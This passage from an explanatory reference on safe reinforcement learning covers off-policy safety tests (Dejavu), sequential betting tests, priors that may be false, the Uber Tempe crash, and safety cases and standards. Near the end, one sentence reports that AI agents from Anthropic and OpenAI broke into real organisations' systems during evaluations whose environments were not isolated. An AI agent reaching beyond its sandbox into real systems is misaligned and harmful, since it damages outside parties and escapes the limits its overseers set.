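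The calculation uses importance weights. Suppose a baseline brakes late in 20% of runs and early in the rest. Over 1,000 runs, 100 of the 200 late stops end in a bump, which carries a penalty of 1, and the early stops carry no penalty. The baseline's average penalty is 0.1. A candidate would brake late in 50% of runs, 2.5 times as often, so each recorded bump counts as 2.5 and the candidate's estimated average penalty is $100 \times 2.5 / 1{,}000 = 0.25$. This estimate doesn't require running the candidate or using a simulator.

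In general, if the baseline is $\pi$ and the candidate $\tilde\pi$, the weight of one action is

$$\rho(s,a) = \frac{\tilde\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)},$$

and the candidate's expected cost on the real machine is an average over the baseline's runs:

$$J_c(\tilde\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(\prod_{i\le t}\rho(s_i,a_i)\Big)c_t\Big].$$

The product is there because a run as a whole becomes more or less likely with every action in it.

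To evaluate a candidate policy by reweighting the baseline's logs, the baseline must sometimes take the actions the candidate would take, and the probabilities of those actions must be known. An old rule-based controller always takes the same action in the same state, so its logs don't show what happens when a different action is taken there. Its operator would first have to add a little randomness to its actions and establish that the randomized version is also safe. A skilled human's actions do vary, but the probability of each action is unknown.

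Long runs cause another difficulty because the weights of their actions are multiplied together. Ten actions with a weight of 2.5 each give a product of about 9,500, so a single run can dominate the estimate. Dejavu assumes a known cap on the product and cuts off anything above it. The cap in the experiments was about 2.72 for an entire run. A candidate that makes every recorded action 0.1% more likely reaches this cap after about 1,000 steps. Tangri and Calliess therefore penalize candidates during training for moving away from the baseline, and Dejavu improves a policy through many small changes.

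### A test that can stop at any time

High-confidence policy improvement requires the operator to choose the amount of data for each test in advance. With too little data, the operator may have to reject a good candidate, and collecting too much wastes runs. Dejavu's test remains valid however often the operator checks the results.

It works like a bet that the candidate is safe. The capital starts at 1, and each recorded run multiplies it by

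$$1 + b\,(m - Y),$$

where $Y$ is the run's reweighted cost as a share of the largest possible value, and $m$ is the cost limit on the same scale, less a small allowance for costs after the recording ends. The size of the bet, $b$, may depend only on earlier runs. Cheap runs make the capital grow and expensive ones shrink it.

If the candidate's true cost is at or above the limit, the bet doesn't make money on average. The chance that the capital ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$, by Ville's inequality (1939). With $\alpha = 5\%$, the operator can deploy the candidate as soon as the capital reaches 20. The operator can check the capital after every batch of runs because the bound covers all the checks together.

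The bet builds up evidence of safety slowly when the limit is a small share of the worst-case cost. In one of the benchmarks, the limit is 5 and the reweighted cost of a run can reach 272 (a maximum of 100 times the cap of 2.72). With Tangri and Calliess's settings, the first candidate needs about 430 runs even if every run has zero cost. If its expected cost is 3, the formula for the minimum gives about 1,060 runs on average, slightly more than the 1,024 that Dejavu was allowed to collect for one test. The method can therefore reject a safe candidate for lack of data.

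This test uses only real runs, so a bad simulator doesn't weaken it. But a bad simulator produces candidates that perform worse on the real machine than in simulation, and those take more runs to pass or never pass. Dejavu accepts candidates from any source, including SPiDR.

### Making one error allowance last

A system that keeps improving needs repeated tests, and the chance of at least one error grows with each test. Suppose an operator allows each test a 7.5% chance of passing an unsafe candidate. If 30 unsafe candidates were tested independently at that error rate, the chance of deploying at least one would be about 90%. Tangri and Calliess note this weakness in high-confidence policy improvement, whose guarantee covers one test at a time.

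Dejavu divides a single allowance over an unlimited number of tests. In the experiments this was 7.5% for the machine's whole lifetime. The first baseline gets half of it, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and number $j$ gets

$$\frac{1}{j(j+1)} .$$

These fractions never add up to more than 1, however long the sequence is. Part of each baseline's share goes to the first candidate tested against it, and the rest is reserved, in shrinking portions, for later candidates.

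When a candidate passes, the allowance its test used is added to the allowance for the next baseline's first test. The allowance can be reused because the guarantee limits the chance of any unsafe deployment, so only the first one counts. If the candidate that passed was safe, its test did no harm and the allowance is still available. If it was unsafe, the guarantee has already failed, and later tests can't make it fail again.

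Tangri and Calliess's formulas give these allowances for the first four tests:

| Test | If every earlier candidate passed | If every earlier candidate failed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.88% | 1.88% |
| Second | 2.71% | 0.94% |
| Third | 3.18% | 0.31% |
| Fourth | 3.48% | 0.16% |

An unbroken series of successes raises the allowance towards 4.8%. Failures reduce it quickly, but a smaller allowance requires only modestly more runs because the capital grows exponentially. With an allowance of 0.16%, the capital must reach 640 instead of 53, which takes about 60% more runs at the same rate of growth. The test of the next candidate can also reuse the runs from a failed test.

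That reuse is valid only if nobody trains or chooses a candidate using the current baseline's runs or test results. Otherwise, the candidate would be tested on data that had influenced its training or selection. Engineers therefore can't correct the simulator with the newest data until a candidate has passed and a new baseline starts its own record of runs.

### Three benchmarks, all simulated

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on a two-legged runner with a speed limit, a robot that navigates around hazards, and a small grid of ice to cross, with 20 random seeds each. In every case, the "production" machine was another simulator with different physics. The runner's motors, for instance, were 10–30% stronger in production than in training, and its body was up to 10% lighter. These tests can check the statistics, but a real machine may differ from its simulator in ways that changing the parameters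 can't reproduce.

| Method | Safety in production | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dejavu | Within its promised failure rate | Highest among the safe methods |
| High-confidence policy improvement | Safe | Barely above the starting policy |
| SPiDR | Safe, after tuning for each benchmark | Lower than Dejavu |
| CPO, which learns directly in production | Often over the limit | Highest |

The promised failure rate over the whole sequence was 10%, with 7.5% for the tests and 2.5% for the starting policy. Twenty seeds are too few to confirm that rate. Even if none had failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 14%, and getting it below 10% takes 29 runs without a failure.

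Dejavu needed a lot of data, an average of 9.6 million production steps per seed on the runner, or about 53 hours at 50 steps a second. Tangri and Calliess call sample efficiency its main limitation. A warehouse with a hundred identical robots could collect that much data in an afternoon, but a proton accelerator or a hospital could not.

The results also show a problem with capping the weights. Without a cap, the average weight at any step is exactly 1. With it, the average was 0.98 on the ice, 0.92 for the navigating robot and 0.80 for the runner, so the assumption that the product never exceeds the cap didn't strictly hold. Cutting off weight can only lower the estimate, which makes a candidate look safer than it is. If a fifth of the weight were missing at every step, the estimate could be up to 20 too low against a limit of 5. The real error was probably much smaller, because the early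 steps count most and the product has had little time to grow by then. Separate test runs of the deployed policies also found no excess failures. But an operator can't run such tests in advance on a real machine, and would do better to treat an average well below 1 as a reason to refuse the candidate.

Tangri and Calliess trained the starting policies in the simulator against much stricter limits, with 0.5 instead of 5 for the runner and 1 instead of 8 for the navigating robot. They chose these limits by testing policies under the worst physics the production machine could have. For a real machine, that worst case can't be looked up. The starting policy then had to pass a statistical check on its own production runs, 256 of them in these two benchmarks, before it could be called safe.

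### What changes underneath, and what an average allows

Dejavu needs independent runs from the same distribution of starting states, on a machine whose dynamics never change. A robot that returns to its dock between tasks comes close to meeting these conditions, but a chemical plant that runs for months without stopping doesn't, because each hour starts in the state where the last one ended. Tangri and Calliess leave continuous operation and changing dynamics to future work.

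If a car's brakes wear down after a candidate policy has passed its test, the certificate still describes the car as it was when tested. But the deployed policy's runs continue to provide data on its actual costs. An operator could apply the same kind of bet to those costs in the opposite direction and stop the policy when they indicate that the limit no longer holds. This would detect gradual wear but not a sudden failure.

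SOOPER updates its set of possible dynamics after every episode, but the way its proof builds that set can stop it from adapting to wear. Each new set contains only dynamics that agree with every earlier set. If 50 episodes with good brakes have ruled out weak ones, the set still excludes weak brakes after the brakes wear down. An engineer could make the program discard old data, but this would increase uncertainty and lead to earlier handovers. SOOPER also assumes that someone resets the machine after every episode, and Wendl and colleagues name learning without resets as an open problem.

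Even when every assumption holds, a policy can satisfy a limit on expected discounted cost and still violate the constraint often. On the runner, each step above the speed limit costs 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the cost limit is 5. A policy that obeys the speed limit for 300 steps and breaks it for the remaining 700 has a discounted cost of 4.9. This policy is safe by the definition in Dejavu's guarantee. SOOPER's theorem also uses discounted cost, but Wendl and colleagues measured undiscounted totals in their experiments, which is stricter here.

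An operator can't get a step-by-step guarantee from either method by setting the budget to zero. SOOPER's estimate is never below zero, so the baseline would control every step. Dejavu's upper bound stays above zero after any finite number of runs, so no candidate would pass. If even one violation is unacceptable, the operator needs a separate monitor such as Simplex underneath, with an invariant set that somebody has justified for that machine.

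## Where does the risk go when the prior is wrong?

Whoever justified an invariant set, an error bound or a baseline may have been mistaken, and a method's guarantee doesn't cover that case. To include it, let $A$ mean that the prior is true, $q$ be the chance that it is false, and $X$ mean that a violation occurs. For a step-by-step promise, $X$ is any step beyond the limit. For a budget promise, it is the use of a policy whose expected cost exceeds $d$. Then

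$$P(X) = (1-q)\,P(X\mid A) + q\,P(X\mid \text{not } A) \;\le\; P(X\mid A) + q .$$

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same accounting to scientific estimates of very unlikely disasters, with $A$ meaning that the scientists' argument is sound. The proofs for zero-violation methods limit only $P(X\mid A)$.

Suppose a method guarantees at most a 0.1% chance of a violation when its prior is true, and the prior has a 5% chance of being false. The total chance of a violation can then be as high as about 5.1%. A proof that lowers the 0.1% to 0.001% lowers this maximum only to about 5.0%, while halving the chance that the prior is false lowers it to about 2.6%. LoSBO's guarantee has no failure probability, so all of its risk comes from the chance that its seeds, slope limit or noise limit are wrong.

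The 5.1% is an upper bound because a false prior doesn't always do harm. SOOPER stayed within its budget in simulation even when random errors broke one of its assumptions, probably because its baselines were cautious. If a false prior led to a violation only one time in ten, the total would be about 0.6%.

### Can anyone estimate the chance that the prior is false?

A manufacturer with records from 99 similar motors can say there is at most a 1% chance that the next one exceeds the steepest recorded slope. An engineer who bounds the error of a one-of-a-kind machine has no records from similar machines with which to calculate such a chance.

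Ord and colleagues suggest asking separately whether the theory is adequate, whether the model built from it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. For a car's brakes, the theory is Newtonian mechanics, the model may leave out heat, and the program that does the calculations may have a bug. If an engineer gives the theory, model and calculations a 99.9%, 95% and 99% chance of being right, the prior has about a 94% chance of being true. Most of the doubt comes from the model, so testing it further would help most.

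Ord and colleagues also looked for evidence of how often careful people make mistakes. They cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. These figures are only a rough guide to how often error bounds are wrong, but they make it hard to defend a claim that an untested prior is 99.99% certain.

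*Safe AI* (2022) warns that several formal methods for combining doubts into one number, including Bayesian networks, can give implausible results. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) concedes that it can be confusing to put a probability on a claim that already contains one, as when an engineer is 95% confident that the chance of a violation is below 0.1%. Instead of calculating a number, other assessors have experts look for "defeaters", which *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes as attacks on the validity of particular claims or evidence.

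Runs without a violation reduce the chance that a prior is false, but only slightly if a false prior would rarely cause one. Suppose an engineer starts with a 5% chance that the prior is false, and a false prior would cause a violation in 1% of runs. After 300 independent runs without a violation, that chance falls to about 0.3%. If a false prior would cause a violation in only one run in 100,000, the same 300 runs would leave the chance at almost exactly 5%.

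A second argument for the same conclusion also helps if it is independent of the first. If each has a 5% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25%. Two simulators that leave out the same physical effect don't provide this reduction in risk, because their errors aren't independent.

An engineer can usually estimate the probability that the prior is wrong only to within a factor of ten or so. That is still useful, because an estimate of 1% to 10% is enough to show that a promised failure probability of 0.1% accounts for only a small part of the risk.

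### The people who test first

Somebody has to find out whether a baseline works before others can rely on it. The crews who tested Auto GCAS flew through well over a thousand automatic recoveries, partly so that pilots in service wouldn't be the first to encounter a bad one. If a learner later starts from such a baseline, its safety record doesn't include anything that went wrong in those tests.

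When companies test on public roads, the risk also falls on people who, unlike test pilots, do not know that a test is under way.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one operator in the driver's seat. Its design relied on assumptions similar to those of zero-violation methods, though it wasn't running one. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) examines those assumptions in detail.

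| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's sensors detected the pedestrian |
| 3.9 | The car came out of a curve, where an attentive driver could have seen her |
| About 2 | Last moment at which full braking would have stopped the car in time |
| 1.2 | The driving system determined that a collision was imminent |
| About 1 | The operator looked up |
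| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |

The driving system never recognised the woman as a pedestrian. It classified her as a vehicle, then a bicycle, then an unknown object, and discarded the history of where she had been each time the classification changed. It also couldn't predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. Uber's staff knew that people did this, as operators had occasionally encountered such pedestrians and their training covered them. The test fleet had also driven this route about 50,000 times. Uber therefore had the knowledge to correct the model, but its engineers hadn't built it in.

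The engineers had also capped the system's braking at 0.71 g, about 7 m/s². If avoiding a collision would take more than that, the system waited one second, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. It would then brake at the maximum only if this could still prevent the crash, not just to make the impact less severe. In Tempe it could no longer prevent the crash, so the system didn't apply emergency braking. Braking at 0.71 g slows a car by about 16 mph every second, and this car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

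By limiting hard braking, the engineers left every case that needed harder braking to the operator, and assumed she would be watching the road. The limit is reasonable in itself, since Cruise later recalled cars that braked unexpectedly.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. On an earlier pass through the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

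Uber had weakened or removed other protections:

- Engineers had switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Simulations by Volvo and track tests by Thatcham Research suggest that these systems could have prevented the crash or made it less severe.
- About five months earlier, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. A new tablet had made the second operator's note-taking easier, but the second person had also been another pair of eyes and a reminder to pay attention.
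- A camera recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video.

NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. Visual Expert, a human factors website, calls this conclusion surprising given what NTSB had established. The objection is reasonable because, although the operator broke the rules, NTSB also cites consistent research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. A designer who relies on a person to catch failures should plan for how people usually behave in that role.

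The research also shows that people detect failures less well when failures are rare. Suppose a car needs help once in 1,000 trips and the operator misses one case in ten, which gives one crash in 10,000 trips. Engineers then make the car ten times as reliable, and the operator, who now has little to do, misses half of the cases. The crash rate only halves, to one in 20,000 trips, instead of falling tenfold.

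An automatic backstop, such as the proton accelerator's interlock, doesn't depend on a person paying attention. But such a backstop can still fail together with the system it protects if both use the same faulty information, as in Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car again, installed cameras that raised an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds, and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It also changed the software to predict people crossing outside crosswalks.

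### When a true prior becomes false

A prior that is true when an engineer signs it off can become false within a year. In the cooling trials of Luo and colleagues, for example, chillers got dirty and sensors drifted. The change can also be organisational. In Tempe, Uber removed one of the two people in each test car, which would have made any assessment that assumed two people out of date.

Suppose each month there is a 1% chance of a change that makes a true prior false. After three years without a check, the prior has a 30% chance of being false, and the average chance over those years is 16%. If engineers check every month, always find the problem and correct it at once, the average is 0.5%. Real checks will miss some changes, but checking regularly may still reduce the risk far more than a tighter proof would.

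*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) reports that BMW monitors the cars that use its Personal Pilot L3 system because real conditions may differ from what the developers assumed, and because the developers may have overlooked some hazardous scenarios. A dedicated team analyses every minimal-risk manoeuvre in the fleet around the clock. The paper reports that all parameters are within the expected norms, but this is the developer's own account.

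### One error in every machine

If a company installs the same prior in a thousand robots, one mistake affects all of them. If engineers instead estimate a prior independently for each robot, and each prior has a 5% chance of being false, about 50 robots will have a false one. With a shared prior, there is a 5% chance that all thousand robots have a false one and a 95% chance that none do. The expected number is 50 in both cases, but a city can cope with 50 faulty robots much more easily than with a thousand that all fail in the same heavy rain.

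Shared errors can be very widespread. Ord and colleagues cite the floating-point fault found in Intel's Pentium processor in the 1990s, which affected three to five million chips and reduced confidence in anything people had calculated with them. Cruise had to recall the collision software on all 950 of its affected vehicles after a single crash.

A fleet also has advantages. A thousand cars that each drive 100 miles a day cover ten million miles in 100 days, so they reach rare conditions much sooner than one car would. A single update can correct every car. Whether this makes up for the shared exposure depends on how quickly the company recognises the fault and how much harm the fleet does before the update arrives.

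### When moving the risk reduces it

Prior knowledge can reduce the total risk as well as move it. In the tank with the unlabelled valve, a learner without any prior can't guarantee an overflow probability below 50%. With a prior that has a 5% chance of being false, the risk is at most about 5%. The risk is lower because the engineer who labelled the valve knew something about it.

Moving the remaining risk can also reduce it. In runtime assurance, for example, the monitor and the fallback are usually much easier to check than the complicated controller. A motor that breaks on a test bench costs much less than one that breaks in a customer's machine. Test pilots and volunteers in medical trials can accept a risk that nobody should impose on passengers or patients without asking them.

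Each of these benefits depends on conditions:

- Engineers must actually inspect the part that now carries the risk. A monitor is no safer for being simple if nobody has checked its boundary.
- A test must reproduce the conditions that matter in service. The routine sander test before the Talerddig collision fell short of this.
- People who accept a risk must know about it and be free to refuse. The pedestrian in Tempe had no such choice.
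- Whoever serves as the backstop needs enough time, information and attention to act, and should not depend on the equipment that is likely to have failed.

Developers similarly let AI agents that use software tools try actions in test environments because they assume these environments are isolated from real systems. In this reference's own comparison, this assumption serves as the initial safe set. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during evaluations. Anthropic attributed its incidents to misconfigured evaluations. The environments were not isolated as assumed, so outsiders bore part of the tests' risk.

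### Recording the assumptions and watching them

Engineers in several industries record their assumptions in a safety case, which Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. For a learner, the top claim might be that the car stays within its limits. That claim would rest on another, that the braking shortfall never exceeds 2 m/s², which would rest on test results. A reviewer can then see which claims depend on the bound and ask who vouched for it.

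Two standards for road vehicles require work of this kind. The current edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise because a function was badly specified or doesn't perform well enough, even when no component has broken. For example, a car may work as designed but be unable to predict a jaywalker. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the standard requires an argument that the function is safe before release and a process for monitoring it in the field after release. The standard has separate clauses for known and unknown hazardous scenarios. A revision has been under way since October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN.

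UL 4600 (*Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, third edition, 2023) covers the safety case for vehicles that operate without human supervision. It ties claims to measurements through safety performance indicators. Each indicator compares a measured value with a threshold, and crossing the threshold means that the associated claim is false (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024, *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*).

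For the braking bound of 2 m/s², a supporting claim could be that no more than one stop in 1,000 falls short by over 1.5 m/s². Engineers can check this daily against the fleet's logs. If the rate rises above the threshold, they have a warning before a stop falls short by more than 2 m/s². This rate is a leading indicator, and UL 4600 doesn't accept lagging indicators, such as collision counts, alone. Leveson's *Managing Operational Risk through an Assumption-Based Leading Safety Indicators Program* proposes a similar programme that starts by identifying the assumptions on which safety depends.

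Someone also has to act on the warning, so Ratiu and colleagues call for clearly defined responsibilities in the operations, safety and development teams, and for a root-cause analysis of each violation. Depending on how much the risk has increased, the company might lower the vehicles' speed, shorten maintenance intervals, restrict where they drive or take the whole fleet off the road. It must also correct the safety case and consider whether a software update requires new indicators.

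Ratiu and colleagues point out three gaps in monitoring: a claim can be false while its indicator stays within the threshold, nobody can attach an indicator to every claim in a large safety case, and a warning may come too late. They propose monitoring the indicators as well. If a loss occurs and no lower-level indicator had crossed its threshold, the set of indicators was incomplete and engineers need to add to it.

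The standards also leave some assumptions out. UL 4600 excludes human drivers' vigilance and their ability to take over, so it would not have covered the assumption that failed in Tempe. ISO 21448 does apply to vehicles that still need a driver, and its measures include handing over authority. UL describes its own requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

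Regulators have begun to require such arguments. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation as built around a safety case. UN News (2026) reported that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system for the whole life of the driving system, and that their virtual test tools must meet credibility criteria. The draft that Sidley analysed also requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles in service, investigate safety-relevant occurrences and report them to the authorities. It is too early to know whether manufacturers will find false assumptions before those assumptions cause harm.
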